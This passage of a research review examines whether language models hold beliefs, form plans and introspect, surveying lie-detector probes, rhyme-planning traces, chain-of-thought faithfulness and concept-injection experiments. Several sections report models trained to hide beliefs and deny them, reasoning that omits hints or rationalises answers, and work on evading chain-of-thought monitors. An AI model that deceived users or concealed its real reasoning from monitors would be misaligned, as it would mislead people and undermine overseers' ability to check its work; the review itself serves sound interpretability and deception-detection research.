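More recent work supports a weak form of uniformity. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a network contains some directions that track truth in general and others that track it only for particular subjects. Probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on most other kinds, including logical, empirical and ethical truth, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training on all the kinds together restored good performance, so one direction worked for all of them even though training on a single kind didn't find it. *Rift* (2026) goes further and reports that a deception probe built on the language model Qwen also works on models from two other families.

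The fourth standard, *use*, is that the model should rely on the signal as an agent relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. A researcher could push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and see whether it recommends a newspaper instead. In a simpler test of this kind, Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along their truth direction, which changed whether the model labeled a statement true or false.

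Levinstein and Herrmann use a story to explain why an accurate signal is not a belief if the model doesn't use it. A man's uncle is always wrong about the stock market, so the man forecasts prices by reversing his uncle's predictions. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what the uncle believes, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe could likewise extract accurate answers that the model never uses. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that probes could decode what models had inferred from several rounds of feedback, but errors in the decoded beliefs did not predict errors in the models' choices. The researchers concluded that they could not determine from the probes whether the beliefs had any causal role.

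Researchers also have a harder time testing whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses grammatical information. If a researcher changes a subject from plural to singular, the verb should change too. But a belief affects output only in combination with goals, so an honest model and a deceptive one could use the same true belief to produce opposite sentences.

### True, commonly believed or in character

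A signal could do quite well on all four standards and still represent only common opinion. Most common beliefs are true, and together they are fairly consistent, cover every subject and are constantly useful to a model that predicts human writing. Farquhar and colleagues add that such a model would benefit from representing what political groups, superstitious people and various famous people believe. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) acknowledges that a model's hypothetical beliefs are difficult to separate from commonly held ones.

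The best way to tell these apart is to test cases where they differ. Popular misconceptions separate truth from common opinion, and opinions from the past separate truth from what a person of that time would say. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes what people believed in some past era from what they would have thought false. Its direction was almost perpendicular to that of a truth probe, which suggests that the model represents the two separately. The paper also notes that the truth probe might be tracking coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

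In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight earlier probes follow a model's "default belief" or the belief of a character it is playing. They defined the default belief as what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant when it has no incentive to lie. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, half of them in the voice of characters such as a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a wizard.

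At first, most of the probes seemed to follow the default belief. On Llama 3.3 70B they mostly scored between 0.86 and 0.94, where the score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true reply above a randomly chosen false one, and 0.5 is guessing. But every false reply came after an instruction to play a character and no true reply did, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction. When the researchers placed both kinds of reply after the same character's instruction, one probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another from 0.90 to 0.33, which means they usually ranked the character's false replies above the true ones. The scores of two other probes hardly changed.

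One reason was that models usually obey and usually tell the truth, so a probe can easily learn to detect obedience instead of truth. The researchers asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the obedient answer as truer, and the exception reversed truth and falsehood in other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included questions where the instruction demanded a false answer. It scored 0.976 even when both replies followed the same character's instruction.

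This is good evidence of a signal that follows what the assistant would say even when the model speaks as someone else. It doesn't show that the signal reflects the assistant's beliefs rather than the truth or common opinion, because the researchers discarded every question the assistant got wrong. It also leaves open whether the assistant is just one more character.

False beliefs that researchers deliberately implant in a model might help here, since they go against both truth and common opinion. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that ordinary truth probes classified these much like things the model really knew. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and trained a stricter probe to find falsehoods across all the subjects. It identified most of the false ones, but it may have detected only that they fitted badly with everything else the model had learned.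 That wouldn't show that the model didn't believe them, since people sometimes believe things that fit badly with the rest of what they know.

### Lies with a known belief behind them

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so testing a lie detector requires examples in which the speaker's belief is known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have enough of them. The usual rule, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) still applies, counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it gets right without that instruction. This assumes that the model believed the same thing in both conversations.

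Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways in which an example can be mislabelled:

- *Reflex.* An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any thought about what they believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing something equally automatic.
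- *Role-play.* In one honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has reason to assure the President that they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own "ramrod straight" posture before it answered, as a novelist might. An author who writes false dialogue isn't lying to the reader.
- *Changed belief.* When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to talk it out of this. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The first instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false statements were honest.

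In another example, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help make a biological weapon, and asked for only a letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. The usual rule wrongly counts this as a lie, even though Gemma told the user what it was doing.

We can infer what people and animals believe from their actions. Someone who says the ice is safe but walks around the pond shows that they don't believe it. A chatbot's only actions are more statements, and when two of them conflict, it is unclear which one reveals its belief. It is also unclear what a chatbot wants, whereas we can usually assume an animal wants food or safety. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying agents that can take other actions, such as writing and running code.

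Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to create lies with known beliefs behind them. They trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit, such as treating every user as a woman, and to deny it when asked. They kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the belief, and checked whether it also affected other tasks. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, the model that treated users as women used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", although nothing in the request indicated the user's gender. Models trained to assume a user's gender did so in an average of 60% of such tests when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. This makes it more plausible that the training produced a belief and not merely a habit of denial.

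Detectors that had done well on prompted lies did much worse on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 for two activation probes and a classifier based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected replies in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They admit that their approach is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself lie detection, so their tests can include only lies that someone can already detect in another way.

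Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined lies that can't be detected from their wording. The data included 190 replies in which Llama 3.3 70B wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." In 78 of them, the model had shown elsewhere that it did know. Claude wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded details of real places, and the researchers put the same denial after each. They used the difference between the average activations for the two sets as a "knowledge direction", which required no labelled lies. It separated lies from identical honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. Directions based on models playing deceptive characters mostly responded to the wording of a denial, regardless of whether it was true.

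A probe that ranks replies well may still catch few lies if it must rarely flag honest replies. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of honest answers, all six detectors they evaluated caught fewer than half of the lies in every model. The best-known result of this kind is a 2025 report by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues fixed an error in how the code set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2%.

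*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a ranking score of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents, but the probe caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, while the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe may be useful for catching falsification, but the signal it detected was in the model reading the transcript, so it can't have been the deceiver's belief.

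A detector that caught every statement a model knows to be false would still miss some deception. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. The model then believes what it says, so any evidence of deception would have to concern what it is trying to make the other person believe.

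Researchers can also start by looking for beliefs in a model's behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a model as having a belief if it answers related questions consistently, and larger models pass this check more often. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and found that, for highly capable models, it predicted responses to new prompts well. An interpretationist may think that having a belief is mostly a matter of being predictable in this way, and a representationalist could use the inferred beliefs as labels for training a probe. But the labels would have to come from prompts where the model has no reason to lie, and the researcher would still have to assume that the model's beliefs stay the same when it does have a reason to lie.

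## A rhyme chosen in advance and whether a plan is an intention

An intention, unlike a belief, involves being set on doing something. The best-known evidence that a language model can be set on something in advance comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the first line: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, looking for a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the second line.

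### Tracing "rabbit" to the line break

Lindsey and colleagues found these features by building a more readable stand-in for Claude:

1. Train an auxiliary network to imitate the feedforward units in all of Claude's layers, using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Run the couplet through the stand-in. Copy the attention patterns from Claude itself, and add a correction wherever the imitation is inaccurate.
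3. Start from the output "rabbit" and calculate how much each active feature contributed to it, then how much earlier features contributed to those.
4. Discard the small contributions, and group features with related meanings by hand.

Features on the word "it" activated features for rhyming with "it" and "eet". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which is a separate token. The "rabbit" features later made Claude more likely to write that word.

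This chain describes the stand-in, which might work differently from Claude, so the researchers also intervened on Claude. The features they manipulated still came from the stand-in. But Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the effects appeared in Claude's own output, and that a misleading stand-in would tend to predict effects that don't occur there.

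With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed as well as the end. The researchers also suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. They then added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the listed successes for "rabbit" actually ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature stands for the animal as much as for the word. (A 2026 repetition with a different technique replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" about half the time.)

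Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the stand-in lacked the right features or Claude doesn't always plan. They also write that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are cases where it worked.

### The shopper and the detective

Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, uses the sentence "I am going to fail this exam" to explain the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's distinction between predictions and expressions of intention. The same words can be either. A student who has failed every other exam in the course may be making a prediction, and can support it with that evidence. A student who wants to annoy their parents may be expressing an intention, and will support it with a reason for failing.

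Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, also imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective changes his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket.

A language model learns to write as the detective does, because when it wrongly predicts someone else's text, training changes the model and not the text. But when the model writes, the text comes from its own predictions, so they help make themselves true. It is then hard to say whether "rabbit" at the line break belongs on the shopper's list or the detective's.

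The activation can't settle whether the state is an intention or a prediction, because it depends only on the text up to that point. It would be exactly the same if a human poet were about to write the second line and Claude were only predicting it. Then "rabbit" would be a guess about the poet's last word, and "like a" would be a guess about the words leading up to it. So if the state is an intention when Claude writes the line and a prediction when the poet does, the difference must lie outside the activation.

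Anscombe argued that to understand intentions we should look first at what people do, and that calling an action intentional does not mention some extra feature it has at the time. We could apply this to the couplet by inserting "His hunger was a powerful" after the first line, which leads naturally to "habit" rather than "rabbit". If Claude treats "rabbit" as a shopper treats a shopping list, it should try to get the line back to "rabbit". If it treats "rabbit" as a detective treats his record of what the shopper buys, it should switch to "habit". No one seems to have published this experiment.

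Some philosophers would find the strain less serious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), many hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and some hold that the intention is itself a belief. But even if intentions are beliefs, a prediction doesn't count as an intention just because it brings about its own truth. A nervous speaker who predicts that they will stammer, and stammers because of that prediction, didn't intend to stammer.

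### Three tests for an intention

Michael Bratman's account offers more to test. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he describes people as "planning creatures" who decide in advance what they will do, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive. Suppose someone intends to visit their sister in Leeds on Friday. They have stopped wondering whether to go, they need to work out how to get there, and they will turn down a dinner in London that evening. An intention thus settles what someone will do, leads them to work out how to do it, and rules out conflicting options.

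At the line break, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, which looks more like a set of candidates than a decision. Having Claude write the second line many times would test whether it had already settled on a word. The activations at the line break are the same in every run, and the runs differ only because the program picks tokens partly at random. If nearly all of them end in "rabbit", the first line was enough to determine the word, but if many end in "habit", the choice depended on something later. Lindsey and colleagues resampled the line 500 times per experiment, but they used the samples to show how interventions changed the ending. Bratman also expects an intention to resist reconsideration, which the experiment with the inserted words would test.

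Researchers have done more work on the search for means. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" in the middle of the line, they found that the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced the comparison with a phrase that suited "habit".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same effect in 23 open models. They showed each model second lines it had written, without the first line or the last word, and asked it to supply the missing word. A line such as "And stood for years, enduring every" should suggest "trick" even to a reader who doesn't know that it has to rhyme with "brick". All 23 models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so their lines tended to lead up to the rhyme.

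A stricter test gave a mostly negative result. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line in Qwen-3 models before the models wrote the second. The larger models often switched to the new rhyme and changed the middle of the line too. But with the new rhyme still imposed, they were no more likely to reach it when continuing these changed lines than when continuing lines they had written for the old rhyme. The changes to the middle of the line evidently didn't help the models prepare for the new rhyme.

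A line may lead up to its rhyme without Claude having *searched* for a means of reaching it. "Rabbit" might promote "like a" only because that phrase often comes before the name of an animal. The experiments with "green" give some evidence of flexibility, since Claude reached the word through "verdant", "wet and" and "vibrant and" in poems about a meadow, the rain and a pile of books. The evidence would be stronger if researchers blocked every comparison in the carrot couplet and Claude found another way to end with "rabbit".

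The claim with the least evidence is that Claude rules out conflicting options. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "habit", but that doesn't show that "rabbit" had been excluding "habit", because the second most likely word would have taken over anyway. In the experiment on where "green" had an effect, the researchers themselves suppressed the other two words, so this doesn't show that Claude ruled them out. A better test would be to strengthen "rabbit" and check whether the "habit" features weaken in later layers.

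The added words also conflicted with the rhyme. Claude ended second lines with "green" after first lines ending in "light", "fall" and "Claude", none of which rhyme with it. A poet who intended to write a rhyming couplet and then decided to end the second line with "green" would have to give up one of those intentions. But Claude's failure to resist is only weak evidence against its having intentions, because the intervention may have been too strong.

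### A word made likely early

The evidence so far also fits a more modest explanation. The first line makes "rabbit" a likely ending, and this makes words that often lead up to "rabbit" more likely too. No state of the model is for the sake of anything, any more than dark clouds are for the sake of rain. Part of this explanation is just arithmetic. If r is the last word of the line and y is the next word, then

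P(y | text) = Σᵣ P(r | text) × P(y | text, r)

for anything that assigns probabilities to whole lines, even a table of word frequencies. Suppose that "rabbit" has a probability of 0.6 and "habit" 0.4, and that the next word is "like" in half of the lines that end in "rabbit" and a tenth of those that end in "habit". Then the probability of "like" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, and it would fall to 0.1 if "rabbit" were impossible. So we can't infer a plan just because the middle of a line suits its ending.

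The experiments on Claude add to the arithmetic by identifying a separate state for the last word and showing that the middle of the line depends on it. They don't show whether Claude would adapt its means if something got in the way. On the modest explanation, blocking the usual route to "rabbit" should just make "rabbit" less likely. If "rabbit" is a plan, Claude should look for another route, and it should also drop the word if the line no longer has to rhyme.

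Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the even simpler possibility that models don't choose anything at the line break and just look back at the first line's last word when they need a rhyme. They trained probes to predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. In the largest models of all three families they studied, these probes did clearly better than probes on the next token. But in ordinary text, probes trained to predict a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

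Ma and Rui then replaced the activations in a couplet whose first line ended in "fright" with those from a version ending in "fear", and did the same for four other pairs of words. The table gives the percentage of second lines that rhymed with the other version's first line when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
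|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Around layer 30, five of its attention heads copied information about the rhyme from the end of the first line to the line break. The other models used the rhyme word itself, although probes detected the same information at the line break in some of them. It would have been wrong to infer a plan from the probes in those models.

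Even in Gemma-3-27B, the experiment doesn't show that the model had chosen a word. Any ending that rhymed with "fear" counted as a success, so the line break may have carried only the sound. A poet can know that the next line must rhyme with "fear" without having decided which word to use. The "rabbit" and "green" experiments are stronger evidence of a chosen word because they changed particular words.

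Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is present in models with only a billion weights. As part of their evidence, they steered the activations at the last word of the first line, which changed the rhyme in every model. But this steering may only change which word the model represents as the one to rhyme with, and that could change the rhyme even if the model had no plan. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

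### Articles, code and games

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over much shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing its features for the coming noun made "an" less likely, but the effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed. The noun features therefore seem to work largely through other features that select the article, rather than by resembling the feature for "an" and promoting it directly. This is what one would expect if the model chooses "an" because of the word it is going to write.

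Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no plan, since the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. They also examined 60 programming problems that the model had solved. They counted a feature as a plan for a later token only if suppressing it removed that token and also changed the next token and at least one in between. By this standard, the model planned in 13 problems and improvised in 11, and the rest received neither label. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires a "1" near the end of the instruction. When the researchers suppressed features for that "1", the model closed the bracket early and its code sorted the pairs the wrong way.

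Another of their examples shows how a state can pass this test without being a plan. The program had to compute a tetrahedral number, and the researchers traced a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. But "find" seems to come before the words that specify which number to compute, and an activation can't depend on later words, so a state that makes "2" more likely at that point can hardly be a decision about the formula. In the same problem, the version of Gemma without chat training had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote the wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign produced the right one, so the two supposed plans were competing, and the model hadn't settled on either in Bratman's sense.

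Nainani and colleagues also cite evidence of planning in networks that play games. One study found that the chess program Leela represents good moves up to three turns ahead. Another found that a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has states encoding the series of pushes needed to solve it. These networks learned by playing, so a bad early move could make them lose the game.

Training on human text puts less pressure on a model to plan. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model doesn't prepare for "accountant" by predicting "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can then predict the noun as if it had prepared. They suggest that models trained on their own outputs face more pressure to plan because they have to continue from their own mistakes. Maar and colleagues found that chat-trained versions of models generally scored higher on their measures of planning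 than versions trained only to predict text, though the chat-trained versions were also better at rhyming.

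## Whether models can report their own thoughts

Asking a language model whether it planned a rhyme takes far less work than tracing its features, but the answer may be unreliable. The model has learned from countless explanations of how people write poems and do sums, so it could give a plausible account of its own thinking that has nothing to do with what happened inside it. Checking the account requires independent evidence of what the network did. The best-known case in which researchers had such evidence involves a sum.

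### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who traced the carrot couplet, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. In one, features for numbers near 36 and 60 activate features for a sum of about 92. In the other, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 promotes answers that end in 5. The first route narrows the answer to several candidates, and 95 is the only one of them that ends in 5.

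When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method that schools teach, but the researchers found nothing like it in the network. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of producing the answers. Its explanation was false but not a lie, since nothing suggests that it knew about the two routes and hid them.

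Lindsey remarked in Scientific American that people may not know how they do mental arithmetic either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of similar ignorance in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

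Nisbett and Wilson also described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part and asked what would influence someone in that situation. These observers tended to name the same influences as the participants, probably because both groups relied on common ideas about why people do things. The same test can be applied to models. If an outsider could have guessed everything in a model's report, the report is not evidence that the model has access to its own internal processes. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is not such evidence, because anyone who learned addition in school could have written it.

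The shoppers did know, however, which stockings they had chosen and that they thought them the best. Nisbett and Wilson questioned whether people know the processes that produce their judgements, not whether they know the judgements themselves.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. For example, the prompt might mention that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, or include the answer in what looked like data for a grading program. If a model chose the suggested option only when given the hint, the hint had probably changed its answer. The researchers corrected for answers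 that would have changed by chance and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model also released in early 2025, did so 39% of the time. The rates depended on the kind of hint. When the prompt presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned this 41% of the time and R1 only 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't just saving space.

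These results show that the written reasoning often left out a cause of the answer, but they don't show why. The model may have been like the shoppers, influenced by something it couldn't identify as an influence. Or it may have represented the hint as its reason and written something else. Only the second would be concealment, but both get the same score on the hint test.

### Working and commentary

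Writing out its reasoning can let a model solve problems it couldn't solve otherwise. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can complete before it produces a token, but it can store an intermediate result in the text and use it later, like someone doing long division on paper. If the model settles on its answer before it starts to write, however, the written reasoning only justifies that answer. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues call these two kinds of reasoning "CoT-as-computation" and "CoT-as-rationalization".

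In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model relies on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the text says, the text was probably commentary. The results varied widely from one set of questions to another.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for reasoning that accompanied a model's answer without producing it. Without altering the prompts or the reasoning, they asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that they tended to say "yes" and found arguments to fit. They found such contradictions in 13% of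 pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

Varying the difficulty of the task also helps. Emmons and colleagues repeated earlier experiments in which models had not mentioned a step in their reasoning, but made that step too hard to do without writing it out. The models then wrote it out where a monitor could see it. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Siddharth Boppana and colleagues compared the written reasoning with the model's activations. On easy questions that mainly required recall, probes could read the final answer from the activations long before a reader could have told it from the text. On hard scientific questions, the answer emerged more gradually, as one would expect if the model was still working it out.

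A model could use Chen's hints just by copying an answer, so the low rates don't show that models can hide a complicated plan from their written reasoning. But even text that takes part in the computation can misdescribe it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced another case, in which Claude had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and the user said the result was 4. Claude can't compute such a cosine internally. The trace showed that it worked backwards from the user's answer to get the value it wrote down for the cosine. The next step in the text used that value correctly, but a reader would mistake the first step for a calculation of the cosine.

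### Planting a thought

All these tests are good at catching false reports. It is harder to show that a true report came from within, because the researcher needs to know what is in the network and also needs to be sure that the model couldn't have learned it from the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that first appeared in October 2025, solved this problem by putting the state there himself. The method is called concept injection:

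1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activation just before it replies. Subtract the average activation for other words. The remainder, v, stands for the concept of bread.
2. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so in half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. Meanwhile, change the activations h at one layer to h′ = h + αv, where α is the strength of the injection.
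4. Have another model check that the reply is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and claims the detection before it mentions the concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best on this check. Opus 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models that Lindsey tested claimed to detect one. Models usually missed weak injections, and very strong ones dominated the reply. After an injection of "dust", for example, Claude reported a speck of dust. After an injection of "ocean", it once said that the ocean remained calm, while denying that it had detected anything.

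To check whether injections simply made Claude more likely to say "yes", Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no". The number of "yes" answers did not rise. Lindsey also tested whether Claude was claiming detections as an excuse to talk about a concept such as bread. When the prompt also invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%. Random changes to the activations had less effect, and Claude noticed only 9 out of 100 even when they were much stronger.

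Lindsey sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- *Accuracy.* The report is true of the model's internal state.
- *Grounding.* It depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- *Internality.* The dependence doesn't run through the model's own output, as it would if the model noticed that it kept writing about bread and drew the obvious conclusion.
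- *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers that it is in the state before it says so, and does not just turn the state into words.

Claude's account of its addition fails the first condition. A model that says it is a transformer is accurate, but if it says so only because it was trained to, the report isn't grounded. To explain the fourth condition, Lindsey imagines stimulating a network so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. It might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because that word has become likely. This is why he asked whether the model had noticed anything. Injecting a "bread" activation makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection with "yes, I detect an injected thought". He regards this as indirect evidence for the fourth condition and says he has not demonstrated it.

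*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a lighter definition of introspection, without Lindsey's internality condition. It doesn't require immediate access, partly because people may also understand themselves by applying to their own behaviour the ideas they use to explain other people's. That may well be true of people, but a researcher learns little from a report that a model infers from its own output beyond what the output already showed. Anyone hoping to discover unexpressed thoughts therefore has a reason to keep Lindsey's condition.

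### Models love apples

Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares concept injection to targeted neurosurgery. It also notes that philosophers and psychologists disagree about introspection, which some regard as an elaborate illusion. Only Anthropic can perform concept injection on Claude, so other researchers have had to repeat the experiment on models with public weights.

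Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model claimed to detect anything when there was no injection. At the best layer, Qwen noticed 54% of the injections, but it never named more than 14% correctly at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses bore no relation to the injected concept, whereas one would expect guesses like "mountain" if the models had partly recognised "volcano".

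Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen still detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. When the injection continued during the reply, wrong guesses came about 12 words in, whereas correct ones took up to 43 words on average. Qwen seems to detect right away that something is unusual, but to name the concept only if continued injection eventually makes it produce the word. If so, "I detect an injected thought" might be introspective, while "and it is about bread" is closer to Lindsey's example of "love". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people also notice something real and then invent an account of it.

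Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a similar division inside Gemma 3 27B. A group of features in the later layers normally pushes the model towards answering "No". Injecting a concept activates earlier features, which differ from concept to concept. These suppress the later group, so the model can answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the later group to the values it has without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model's ability to name the concept depended mostly on other parts of the network.

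Some evidence does suggest that models can report their own thoughts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, then tried to recover the concept from the model. With helpful information in the prompt, the recovered concepts carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected ones, where perfect recovery of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection makes its own concept more probable whether or not the model recognises it, and that the experiment doesn't clearly separate this effect from recognition.

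### Alarms

A model that detects injections without identifying their content might only be detecting that something is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's trials "my activations were altered" and "something is odd" are always true together. They added trials with a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with some concept, but didn't alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had distinguished injections from ordinary trials fairly well, but they often classified these new trials as injections too.

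That mistake is excusable, since the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. But the models did no better when the researchers added a third answer for manipulated prompts. Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) describes a related limitation in a much smaller Llama model.

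A model that can't identify the source of a thought may still be introspecting, just as someone can notice a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it that morning or remembered it. Singh and colleagues accept this, and their main objection concerns what it takes to represent one's own states at all. All of a network's computations use its activations, including those that classify a film review as favourable, and no one regards that as introspection. Singh and colleagues therefore require "second-order" computation, in which one state represents something about another. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size would pass the injection test without introspecting.

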